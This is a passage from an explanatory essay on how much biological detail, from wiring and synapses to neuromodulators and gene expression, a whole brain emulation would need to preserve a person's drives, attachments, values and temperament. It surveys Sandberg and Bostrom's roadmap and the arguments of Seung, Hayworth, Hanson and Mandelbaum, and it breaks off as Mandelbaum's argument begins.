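# How much biological detail a brain emulation needs to preserve personality and motivation

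## The eleven levels of emulation and what it means to preserve a person's wants

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, meant to behave as that brain would. To make one, researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to identify its cells and how they connect, and run the result as software. Nobody has done this for a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. Basic models cover nearly all the neurons of a roundworm and of a fruit fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts human emulation a few decades away.

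Besides its wiring, a brain contains chemicals that alter how its cells respond, other kinds of cell around the neurons, and hormones from the blood. Every cell also keeps adjusting which proteins it makes. How much of this must an emulation include for the emulated person to want what the original wanted? In their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the choice of necessary biological details a central unresolved question, but they leave the preservation of personality outside their scope.

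Some proposals for making advanced AI safe would depend on trusting emulated people. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presented emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that shares human aims because it comes from human brains. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sceptically discusses a plan to copy trusted individuals and run them during a critical period. Such plans would fail in their purpose if the copies did not want what the original people wanted.

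### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the terms that the field still uses. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007. They use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward behaviour, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer, for example, copies the workings of its processor and memory but ignores the currents inside the chips.

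Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation mathematically. Suppose a system has a state *x* that changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) under input *I*, and produces the output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system has state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same output within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, the states of the two systems can be paired one to one so that *F* is the same rule as *f*. Because noise and chaos rule out an exact match for brains, they require only that the emulation's behaviour fall within the range expected of the original.

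Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a diary-trained model can repeat the preferences the writer recorded, but it has no basis for predicting what the writer would want when facing a choice unlike any in the diary.

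### The eleven levels

A brain emulation copies internal causes "at some chosen level". John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, proposed a scale of possible levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. Higher numbers mean finer detail, and from level 4 to level 10, each level includes what the previous one contained.

| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and the steps for processing it, as in early AI programs; no cells |
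| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as working units, joined by a plan common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds single electrical pulses ("spikes"), the firing habits of neurons and the changing state of their connections |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds the cell membrane: its ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through), voltages, currents and modulation states |
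| 6 | Metabolome | Adds the concentrations of small molecules, including signalling chemicals, in each part of a cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those structures sit and the inner geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule and its random behaviour |
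| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A coarse model needs little computing power, but its builders must understand what each part of the brain accomplishes. A fine model needs far more data and computing, but its builders need less understanding of the brain because they can rely on basic mechanics and chemistry, which are well known. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates that an emulation needing more than 10²⁷ million instructions per second, roughly the demand of level 7, is unlikely ever to be feasible. The inputs are largely Sandberg's own guesses, so the boundary could easily be off by a level. If a person's wants turn out to depend on the detailed activity of genes in every cell, emulation could be possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

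Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to use different levels of detail in different parts of the system, so it could model one brain region at level 4 and another at level 6.

### Scale separation

No practical emulation could track every molecule. Brain emulation therefore depends on scale separation, the condition in which a summary can replace small-scale events without changing what happens on the larger scale. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. This interaction produces a few patterns of light, called modes, that grow and fade. In the simplest case, the atoms settle much faster than the modes change, so the state of the light determines the average state of the atoms, and equations for the light alone predict what the laser will do. Computers also have scale separation, since one can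 follow the logic of a program without following the electric currents that carry it out.

Turbulent fluid has no such gap between scales. Eddies of every size affect one another, so a model that omits the small ones gets the large ones wrong. If brains were like this, emulation would fail at any level short of the finest, because a model at a middle level would lack causes that matter at that level and could not be derived from within it. Such a model might still usefully simulate a particular phenomenon, but it would not reproduce the brain's internal causes. According to Sandberg, if there is a suitable gap, a model finer than the gap gains no fidelity and a coarser one loses functions.

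Sandberg and Bostrom name several places where the gap might lie. A simple rule for signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry of each connection between neurons. At a smaller scale, average concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that an emulation could average over small columns of cortex and ignore single neurons. They also mention an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, which counts against averaging over them, at least in some circuits.

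Some theorists doubt that the brain has any such gap. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, summarises Milinkovic and Aru's view that biological computation is "scale-inseparable", meaning that processes from ion channels up to whole-brain rhythms are so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. But tight coupling alone does not rule out scale separation. Changing a laser's atoms also changes its beam, and scale separation requires only that a summary of the atoms captures their effect. To rule out emulation, one would have to show that no adequate summary exists for the inside of a neuron.

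Sandberg and Bostrom propose settling this by emulating a small piece of nervous system at several resolutions and finding the coarsest emulation that still works like the original. The result would hold for the function the researchers tested, but a resolution that suffices for seeing or walking might be too coarse for whatever makes one person more anxious than another.

### The ingredients and their places on the ladder

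A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter that makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through what synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that most neuroscientists regard synapses as the main place where the brain stores information, although conclusive proof is still lacking. Level 4 is the first level of the ladder to represent synapses individually and let them change. Many synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly under repeated use, which a model can usually capture with one to three extra variables per synapse.

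A signalling chemical binds to proteins on the receiving cell called receptors. A fast receptor is an ion channel that opens within about a millisecond. Level 4 can include its effect in the strength and timing of the synapse, while level 5 represents the channel itself. A slow receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, whose effects can last from a fraction of a second to minutes or longer. Level 5 represents this chain only as a setting of the membrane, called a "modulation state". Levels 6 and 7 include the molecules involved in the reactions.

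A neuromodulator is a chemical signal, such as dopamine, serotonin or a neuropeptide (a small protein), that changes how neurons and synapses respond. Neuromodulators act largely through slow receptors, and many reach cells well beyond a single synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators known in 2008. Emulations first include the effects of neuromodulators at level 5 and their concentrations at level 6.

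Gene expression, which belongs to level 7, means which genes a cell is using and how much of each product it makes. Among other things, it determines how many receptors and channels of each type a neuron has. A level 5 model can still include the results of gene expression by fixing the number of channels at its value on the day of the scan, but it has no way to change that number later.

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. They insulate neurons and regulate the fluid around them, and one kind, the astrocyte, may take part in computation. Hormones are chemical signals that glands release into the blood, such as cortisol, which rises under stress. Neither glia nor hormones have their own level, because the levels differ in how finely a model describes its parts, not in which parts it includes. One could build a level 9 model of every neuron and leave out all the glia, or add glia to a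 level 5 model as extra cells, perhaps with coarser time steps since they signal more slowly. A model of the body would supply hormones to the brain model as concentrations that vary over time, which is level 6 detail.

So calling an emulation "level 6" only partly specifies what it contains. Newer schemes use several scales. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on the accuracy of the connectome, the share of neurons, cell types, plasticity (the capacity of connections to change), the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) sets minimum requirements for a faithful emulation, including non-neuronal cells, interacting neuromodulator systems and a virtual body. Schons adds that the accuracy needed to preserve identity is "absolutely unclear".

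### What would count as success

The levels describe how a model works inside, and Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate scale of criteria for what the finished model achieves. Criteria 1 to 3 run from an inventory of the brain's parts to a model with recognisable brain activity, such as sleep and waking states. Three of the later criteria concern a person's wants.

- Criterion 4, a species-generic emulation, shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of a human being, though of no one in particular.
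- Criterion 5, an individual emulation, has activity more like that of the original brain than like that of any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.
- Criterion 6a, a person emulation, can take over a social role. In the limiting case, people who know the original cannot tell from its responses which of the two they are dealing with.

Criterion 6b requires conscious experience of the same kind as the original's, and 6c requires the emulation to be a true continuation of the person. Sandberg and Bostrom examined criteria 1 to 5 and set aside 6a, 6b and 6c, which they considered poorly understood and hard to test. They thought it unclear to what extent an emulation that met criteria 4 and 5 would also meet these three.

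As a result, the roadmap never settled what it takes to preserve someone's values. Criterion 5 comes closest, but it relies on a comparison with other brains, and a person can change a great deal while remaining more like their former self than like anyone else. Someone who has become reckless after a head injury would meet this criterion because they keep their memories, their skills and most of their habits. Criterion 6a would detect more changes, since a spouse would notice the recklessness, but it depends on the behaviour that observers see.

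### What the experts guessed

In an informal poll, workshop participants considered what resolution emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics.

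This is thin evidence. The roadmap names thirteen participants, all invited by the organisers to discuss how to build an emulation. The consensus range is also wide enough to include most of the later dispute. A level 4 model has spikes and synapses but need not represent neuromodulators, while a level 6 model includes the concentration of each one. Sandberg still used the poll in 2014 to set the average level of detail in a forecast of when emulation might arrive, though he stated that nobody knows what resolution is needed.

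Fiala thought that level 4 was the least detailed level that would capture what is specific to an individual brain. He thought an emulation would probably need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, protein changes and the randomness of synapses add to the brain's computation. If that is right, much of what distinguishes one person from another might lie in wiring and synapses, while the finer machinery is broadly alike in everyone. Other participants disagreed and thought that capturing the properties of individual brains would require at least level 5.

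Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated how likely it is that an emulation would need each of thirteen complications. They call the estimates informal.

| Likelihood of being needed | Complications |
|---|---|
| Very likely | Short-term adaptation of synapses; neurotransmitters and neuromodulators still to be discovered; ion channels still to be discovered |
| Likely | The spinal cord |
| Somewhat likely | Volume transmission (signals that spread through the fluid between cells); the body's chemical environment, hormones included; the growth of new neurons and the remodelling of existing ones |
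| Possible | Glia; ephaptic effects (neurons affecting their neighbours directly through electric currents) |
| Very unlikely | The brain's electrical activity at the moment of the scan; quantum computation; analog computation; true randomness |

These ratings are for emulation in general, and the order could well differ for wants. The spinal cord ranks above the body's chemistry because an emulation without it would lose learned control of the body and might spend months relearning to move. But Sandberg and Bostrom observe that people with spinal injuries remain the same people. Hunger and thirst, by contrast, depend directly on chemical signals from the body. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest that one could ignore the growth of new neurons in an emulation that has to work faithfully for only a few days, but that doesn't cover an emulated person who is to hold a position of trust for years.

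The low rating for electrical activity at the moment of the scan has the best support. Some people whose brain activity stopped for a time during near-drowning in cold water have recovered and kept their identity. Whatever maintains a person's lasting wants can apparently survive such a pause, so a scan need not record the brain's ongoing electrical activity.

A larger and more recent poll found no agreement on the necessary detail. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of long-term memory, and 70.5% agreed that it lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular detail. But when asked which features would have to be read out to recover a memory, a majority ruled out only the atomic details of molecules and anything smaller. Respondents also estimated how likely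 it was that an emulation of a preserved animal brain with a complete structural map could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40% with recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% with recordings from the same animal. Response rates were low, at 12.1% among memory specialists and 7.3% among the rest. The questions were also about memory, and nobody has asked a comparable group about motives.

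According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), most people who preserve brains in the hope of later revival believe that preservation methods should keep as much molecular structure as possible, because no one yet knows which details are essential.

### Four kinds of want, and three questions

Motivation, meaning what a person wants and avoids and how strongly, has several parts, and an emulation could keep some while losing others. Drives are recurring bodily urges such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire and addictive cravings. Attachments bind a person to particular people, places and projects. Considered values are the aims and principles that a person endorses on reflection. Temperament, a lasting readiness to feel fear, anger or pleasure, belongs to personality but influences all the others.

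Imagine a woman who stopped drinking ten years ago and is raising a son. She still craves alcohol now and then, worries easily, loves her son, and has resolved never to drink again. An emulation of her might state the resolution word for word and remember every reason for it, but feel the craving twice as strongly. Although no belief or memory would be missing, her conduct could change within a week, because copying had weakened the resolve that other people relied on.

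For each ingredient of the brain, then, one can ask three things about its part in such wants.

- Must researchers measure it in the particular brain they are copying?
- Would a generic value do, taken from other brains of the species or from other cells of the same type?
- Must it keep changing as the emulation runs?

What the scan has to capture depends on whether the emulation can use a generic value or needs the individual's own. If all neurons of a given type have a similar mix of ion channels, researchers can measure that mix once, in donated tissue, and use it for everyone. If the mix varies with a person's history, they must measure it in that person's brain. They cannot repeat the scan if it misses the mix, because the currently proposed scanning methods destroy the tissue.

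*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes forward dynamics, which describe how neurons in a given state respond to input from moment to moment, from update rules, which describe how experience and body chemistry alter synapses and cells over hours, days and years. According to the memo, most demonstrations so far leave out the update rules. An emulation without them could not learn or form new memories, and in the memo's estimate its behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes at most.

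Biological details can differ between people, change over time, do both, or do neither. A gene variant differs between people but stays the same for life, so an emulator would have to read it once but never update it. The hormones that regulate thirst work in much the same way in everyone, but their levels change by the hour. Synaptic strengths both differ between people and change over time. How much individual detail an emulation needs may also depend on the kind of want. A generic model of the hypothalamus, the region that governs hunger and thirst, might give an emulated woman an ordinary appetite, but her love for her son has to be copied from her own brain.

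## The view that wiring and cell types are enough

The least demanding of the main views holds that a structural scan, run as a level 4 or level 5 model, would preserve the person. The scan would show which of the person's neurons connect, where each synapse sits and how large it is. For the rest, researchers would measure how each type of neuron responds to input, using tissue from other people or from animals, and the emulation would give every neuron in the scan the standard behaviour of its type.

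The best-known defenders of this view are the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Kenneth Hayworth and the economist Robin Hanson. Hayworth and Hanson took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop. Seung argues from what a personality is, Hayworth from surgeries that stop and restart the brain, and Hanson from how evolution builds signal-processing systems.

### Seung's streambed

Seung (2012) argues in *Connectome* that neural connections, rather than genes alone, are the main biological basis of a person's identity. The genome hardly changes during life, but the connectome changes as synapses form, disappear, and grow stronger or weaker, and as neurons grow and lose branches, die, or are born. The connectome can therefore reflect both what a person inherited and what has happened to them since.

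In a passage reprinted by the website The Marginalian (2012), Seung distinguishes two selves. One changes from moment to moment, as when a person gets angry and then cheers up, and arises from rapidly changing neural activity. The other keeps childhood memories and stays largely constant, and is what people usually mean by personality. Seung places this stable self in the connectome and compares it to a streambed. Neural activity flows through the connections like water through the bed, which directs the water and is slowly reshaped by it.

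Kriegeskorte (2012), reviewing *Connectome*, points out that Seung's claim that people are their connectomes is much stronger than saying that they are their brains. Seung proposes that the processes inside each neuron, and the neuromodulators that spread beyond particular synapses, may not be essential to personality. If so, level 4 would be sufficient. The Scientific American blog post *The Age of Connectome* adds that Seung thinks the connectome may explain intelligence, memory and perhaps mental disorders. Mental disorders matter most for motivation, because depression and addiction change what people want. If such conditions turned out to be patterns of wiring, a scan could capture much more than memories.

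In an interview with Time, *Is the wiring pattern of your brain what makes you uniquely “you”?*, Seung suggests that neural activity would represent a remembered song the same way in all birds, in a "universal code". If so, researchers would need to work out the code only once, even though each bird has its own connectome.

### Hayworth's scan

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) imagines how a hospital might make an emulation in 2110. Technicians pump a fixative, glutaraldehyde, through the patient's blood vessels to lock proteins in place, followed by a second chemical to fix the fats. They stain the cell membranes with heavy metals, replace all the water in the brain with plastic resin and harden it in an oven. Diamond knives cut the block into strips 100 micrometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph the surface of each strip, an ion beam removes the top 5 nanometres, and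 the cycle repeats 20,000 times. Software then traces every neuron, estimates the type and strength of every synapse, and uses a further century of neuroscience to work out how each part should behave.

The resolution is finer than the 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres that workshop participants agreed on for emulation at levels 4 to 6. Hayworth's fixation would also hold ion channels and receptors in position, so the plastic block would contain much more than wiring. But the stain he describes shows membranes without identifying the proteins in them, so people who doubt that wiring is enough could accept his preservation method and still want a different scan.

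Hayworth identifies the self with a person's "memories, skills, and proclivities" rather than with moment-to-moment awareness. He uses "memory" broadly to include facts and events, ways of perceiving, and learned physical and mental reactions to particular circumstances. He says these lie mostly in the synaptic connectivity of the cerebral cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures that help select actions and form habits.

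He attributes the demand for molecular detail to a mistaken belief that each person has a unique momentary self, which copying would destroy. Some people may want the detail for that reason, but others accept his account of identity and want it because they doubt that connectivity determines how strongly a person reacts.

### From synapse size to synapse strength

A synapse's strength is how much the receiving neuron's voltage changes when the sending neuron fires. A still image from an electron microscope can't show that change, so researchers estimate strength from the size of the contact between the two neurons. A larger contact has room for more receptors on the receiving side and more places to release neurotransmitter on the sending side, so a signal that crosses it tends to have a larger effect. Software can measure the contact's area and convert it into an estimated strength.

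Holler, Köstinger, Martin and colleagues tested the link between a synapse's size and its strength in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). They recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between the same two cells. Strength increased linearly with size, so a scan can be used to estimate the strength of connections of that kind. They studied only one class of excitatory neuron in one part of the mouse brain, and other connections may need their own conversion factors. Size also indicates a synapse's strength only at the time of the scan, not how readily it will change afterwards.

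The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that about 100 bits would describe a synapse, including its partners, strength, type and position. With 170 trillion synapses, a human brain would need roughly 2 petabytes. The memo also lists properties of whole neurons, such as the voltage at which a cell fires and the density of its ion channels. On the wiring view, these values would be taken from a library of cell types. If they vary between people within a cell type, measuring synapses more precisely will not recover each person's values.

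### Stopping the brain and starting it again

Hayworth's main evidence comes from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, a procedure surgeons have used since the late 1950s. It lets them repair, for example, a bulging artery deep in the brain that would bleed catastrophically if cut while blood was flowing. They cool the patient's body and brain to about 10°C, which protects the brain while it is without oxygen, then stop the heart and circulation for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating at that temperature, and surgeons use the electrical silence to check that the brain is cold enough. Afterwards they restore circulation and warm the patient, who wakes much as people do from ordinary anaesthesia.

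Hayworth refers to hundreds of reports of patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives. In the paper on their survey of neuroscientists, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Percy and colleagues, who reported full preservation of cognitive abilities in patients with "high cognitive needs". Reports of good recoveries do not give a success rate, and cognitive tests do not measure motivation. Still, one patient waking with their memories and character intact is enough to refute the idea that these exist only as continuous electrical activity. These cases are stronger evidence than accidental near-drownings because the surgeons control the temperature and monitor the brain's electrical silence.

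The emulation Hayworth imagines therefore starts in a state like that of a patient waking from the operation, rather than from a record of which neurons were firing.

Surgery that cools the brain until its signals stop doesn't show that wiring is enough. An hour of cold leaves most of the brain's molecules where they were and slows the reactions that would alter them. Receptors, ion channels, the chemical tags that switch proteins on and off, and the marks on DNA that regulate genes can all survive it, as do the patient's glands and gut. If a patient wakes as anxious as she was before, the cause could be her synapses or any of these. To separate the role of wiring from that of molecular state, one would need a case in which the wiring survived but the molecular state didn't, and surgery provides none.

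Chilling may disturb the wiring more than the molecules. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on the branches of the receiving neuron. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirov and colleagues (2004) in which spines on mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, vanished in the cold and returned to the same places on rewarming. If this also happens in chilled surgical patients, something other than the spines must mark where they belong, perhaps a surviving contact or a cluster of proteins. A scan of a warm brain might capture the resulting spines well enough, but the experiment weakens the claim that the visible connection is the only lasting record.

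Drugs that block protein synthesis disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during training or shortly after, but not if it receives them six or more days later. This suggests that established memories do not need a constant supply of new protein, at least over the time such a drug acts, though they could still depend on proteins already in place.

### Hanson's argument from signal processing

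None of this explains why generic models of cell types should be enough for the rest of the brain. Hanson offers a reason in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias that replies to the writer Timothy B. Lee. The same reason underlies the view of emulation in his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016). There he defines an "em" as a signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular brain, and says it would have the same mental habits as the original person.

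Hanson was replying to Lee, who had argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both and wrote a specification of which details matter. The brain has no such specification, Lee argued, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and small mistakes will grow as they do in a weather forecast.

1. Evolution has shaped brains over millions of years to process signals, which means keeping a useful relation between what comes in and what goes out.
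2. Any physical signal processor has vastly more variables than the signals it handles. The position of every atom in it is a variable, and hardly any of them matter individually.
3. If those other variables could freely disturb the signals, the outputs would no longer depend on the inputs in the right way. A working signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely separate, or "decoupled", from the rest of its physics.
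4. What the processor does thus depends on a small set of variables and on the rules by which each part turns its inputs into outputs.
5. A model that copies those variables and rules accurately enough will do what the original does, even if its builders cannot explain how the whole thing works.

The first step of Hanson's argument does not hold for the weather. No selection process shaped the atmosphere to keep a signal clean, so there is no reason to expect its small disturbances to stay out of the large patterns. If Hanson is right, brains should have the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap had to assume.

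In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) and the surrounding exchange, Lee answered that finding the key signals requires understanding how the brain works after all. Hanson replied that one needs only a decent model of each cell type as a signal processor, and that good models of some types already existed. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythms in brain activity that might bind separate features into a single concept. An emulation with correct neurons and connections would produce these rhythms even if nobody knew what they were for.

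Hanson supports the argument with artificial ears, which about 200,000 people were using in 2011. The makers of these devices did not model all the physics of a living ear. He concedes that a person with one real and one artificial ear could probably hear the difference. The comparison is also weak because an implant wearer still has a living brain that can learn to interpret an odd signal. An emulation replaces the brain itself, so nothing remains to make that adjustment.

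The physicist Richard Jones, reviewing the book, objected that the brain has no clean "digital abstraction layer" because nobody designed one, and that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answered that evolution does produce modular designs, such as organs. Muscles and lungs also work through molecules, yet engineers have built working substitutes for several organs without modelling them molecule by molecule. He added that most people who think ems are possible expect to need scans with "substantial chemical" as well as spatial resolution. His position is therefore less restrictive than Seung's, since he would include whatever chemical detail the cell models turn out to require.

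A reader of Overcoming Bias raised the harder case of a programmable chip that Adrian Thompson configured by artificial evolution. The resulting circuit worked, but it relied on stray electrical effects that an engineer would have tried to suppress, so a model of its official components would have failed to reproduce its behavior. Selection for a function therefore does not by itself guarantee decoupling. But brains have to keep working through fever, injury and growth, which such a circuit may not, and a design that depended on delicate accidents would be poorly suited to that. Hanson cites this robustness, noting that people still function after a blow to the head or a moderate dose of a drug. In *Singularity Rising*, James Miller also thinks brains are robust enough for emulation to be possible, but he warns that moving one to a computer might introduce changes that brains have had no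 chance to evolve protection against.

The argument has a larger gap, even if brains decouple as Hanson expects. It shows that some small set of variables would be enough but doesn't identify them, and Hanson says nobody knows how many there are. The amount of dopamine in a region could be one of them, since the brain uses it as a signal. Decoupling makes emulation at some manageable level more likely, but it doesn't establish that this level is 4 or 5.

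### What neuroscientists believe

Seung and Hayworth both rely on the belief that synapses hold lasting memories. In *What is memory?*, Poo and colleagues (2016) described "a clear consensus" that memories are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran their survey partly to find out whether such a consensus existed.

They sent 28 questions to two groups between August and October 2024. The first group was researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses replied. The second was drawn from the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 of 3,830 replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have reduced the number of people who replied because of existing views on emulation.

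Like Poo and colleagues, 70.5% of respondents placed long-term memory mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, but support weakened when the questions became more practical. Only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory from a static snapshot of an entire brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity. The median estimate of the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain at least some decodable memories was 41%, but few respondents gave answers near that figure, and estimates clustered around 10% and 75%.

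The question that produced the 40% median for emulation is close to Seung and Hayworth's proposal, since it combined individual wiring with generic cell behaviour. The median was 62% for a second question, which added recordings from the same animal. The recordings may not explain the increase, because the second question also assumed a complete map, made at whatever scale turns out to be critical for memory, and that alone could have raised the estimates.

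Memory researchers do not all describe memory as a fixed map. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* surveyed eight of them, and most said that memories are stored across synapses, cells and circuits together. In some experiments, scientists label the neurons that were active while an animal learned something, then activate them with light to bring the memory back. Because this method labels and activates whole cells, it cannot show that particular synapses hold the memory. Recordings also show that the neurons that represent a place can change over time even when the place does not. Either the brain compensates for these changes, in which case an emulation might also tolerate some errors, or the memory depends on something that a map of one moment does not fully capture.

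### A preserved memory and a preserved want

The evidence from surgery and the survey concerns memory and general ability. A person can keep both and still come to want different things, so the wiring view is much less well supported for motivation.

Hanson's main claim in 2011 was that emulations could replace human workers, and he thought "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough for that. A slightly drunk clerk can still file papers correctly, but may be quicker to quarrel and more eager for another drink. The brain's tolerance of chemical disturbance is good evidence that skills survive it, but poor evidence that motivation does, because drugs often change what people want.

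In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked where the desires of artificial minds would come from. Hanson answered that brain emulations would inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" and would have mostly the same range of desires as people do. That range covers both timid and reckless people, so an emulation could have human desires without having those of the person who was scanned.

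The view is most plausible for wants that people learn. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues illustrate long-term memory with an animal that recoils from a taste because a food made it ill six months earlier. This memory is itself an aversion, so a method that copied the memory would copy the aversion. Much of a parent's attachment to a child presumably develops in a similar way, as years of experience alter synapses. Hayworth's broad sense of memory includes learned ways of reacting, so it covers cases like these.

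Drives and temperament fit this view less well. Hayworth locates the self mostly in the cortex and basal ganglia, while hunger, thirst and much of fear depend on other regions. In *To Be a Machine*, Mark O'Connell reports that Sandberg called the inventor Ray Kurzweil's picture of brain emulation too crude because it ignored the "subcortical mess of motivations". Hayworth's scan would include those regions, but it is uncertain whether their wiring also determines how strong a drive is, such as the former drinker's craving.

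Defenders can reply that differences in strength may be differences in wiring. One person may be more fearful than another because certain connections are larger or more numerous, and a scan would show that. Models built from a fruit fly's wiring already reproduce part of its feeding behaviour, though this is an instinct flies share rather than an individual fly's preference. A direct test would be to measure the preferences of two animals of the same species, scan both, and run both emulations with the same generic values for each cell type. If wiring is enough, the emulations should differ in what they seek and avoid just as the animals did.

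## The view that brain chemistry must be modelled

If researchers ran that test on two animals whose preferences differed because of their chemistry, both emulations would use the same generic values for each cell type and so could not reproduce the difference, however good the scans were. People who expect such failures think an emulation needs level 6, which tracks the concentrations of signalling chemicals, or level 7, which adds proteins and gene activity. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, goes further and argues that a copy of the wiring might have no motivation at all.

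A level 5 model of a man scanned just after lunch can start with the settings of someone who has eaten, but it contains no chemicals that could change those settings by evening. In a level 6 model, rising and falling chemical concentrations change them. Cells also make more or fewer receptors over weeks, and only models at level 7 or above can represent this.

Thirst comes and goes with no obvious change in the brain's wiring. Researchers recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice as the animals worked for water and gradually drank their fill. When the mice were thirsty, a smell that signalled water triggered activity that spread rapidly through the brain. Once they were sated, the same smell caused only a brief change in activity, and they did nothing. When the researchers used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus of sated mice, activity across the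 brain returned to the pattern seen during thirst. An emulation therefore needs some way to represent the body's need for water, but it may not need detailed chemistry in all 34 regions, because activating one group of neurons was enough to restore the pattern.

### One circuit, several behaviours

Mandelbaum takes much of his biology from a 2013 paper by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who asked what one needs besides a wiring diagram to understand a nervous system. Their main example is a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls a crab's stomach. It produces two rhythms, one continuous and one occasional, and many of the neurons can switch between them. Neuromodulators act on every neuron and every synapse in the cluster. With one mixture of modulators, a synapse that is plainly visible under the microscope may have no effect, while with another it is strong. A modulator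 can also make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or turn a whole circuit on or off. (Mandelbaum attributes the finding about every neuron and synapse to the roundworm, but it comes from the crab.)

One roundworm circuit is closer to wanting. The sensory neuron ADL detects a pheromone, a chemical that other worms give off. ADL's ordinary synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, help draw the worm towards other worms. The gap junctions lead to a hub neuron, which a neuropeptide receptor can silence without blocking ADL's synaptic signals. The same wiring therefore supports both approach and avoidance, and a researcher with only the wiring map cannot tell which a particular worm will show. Bargmann's earlier review, *Beyond the connectome*, concludes that each wiring map contains several circuits, some active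 and others latent at any given time.

Vertebrates have similar switches. Around dawn, certain cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes gap junctions on the pathway from the rods and shifts the eye from night vision to day vision.

Even without a modulator, the same wiring can produce different activity. In one experiment, researchers took two crab neurons that have no natural connection and used a computer to make each inhibit the other, so that they fired in alternation. The rhythm's speed changed greatly when the researchers altered the strength of the artificial synapses, and also when they altered the size of a single current through a cell's membrane. An emulator can estimate a synapse's strength from its size in a scan, but the image has no comparable feature that would show the size of the current.

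All this is strong evidence against emulating a brain from its wiring diagram alone. It is weaker evidence against Seung and Hayworth's view, because the standard behaviour they would give each cell type could include its standard response to each modulator. The crab's two rhythms also occur in one animal at different times, so they don't show that two crabs with the same wiring would differ in any lasting way.

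### Mandelbaum's argument

Mandelbaum argues that copying a person's connectome might not copy their psychology, and that the copy might therefore be useless.

1. A connectome records which neurons connect to which. It omits serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, the hormones in the blood, and even the electrical links between neurons.
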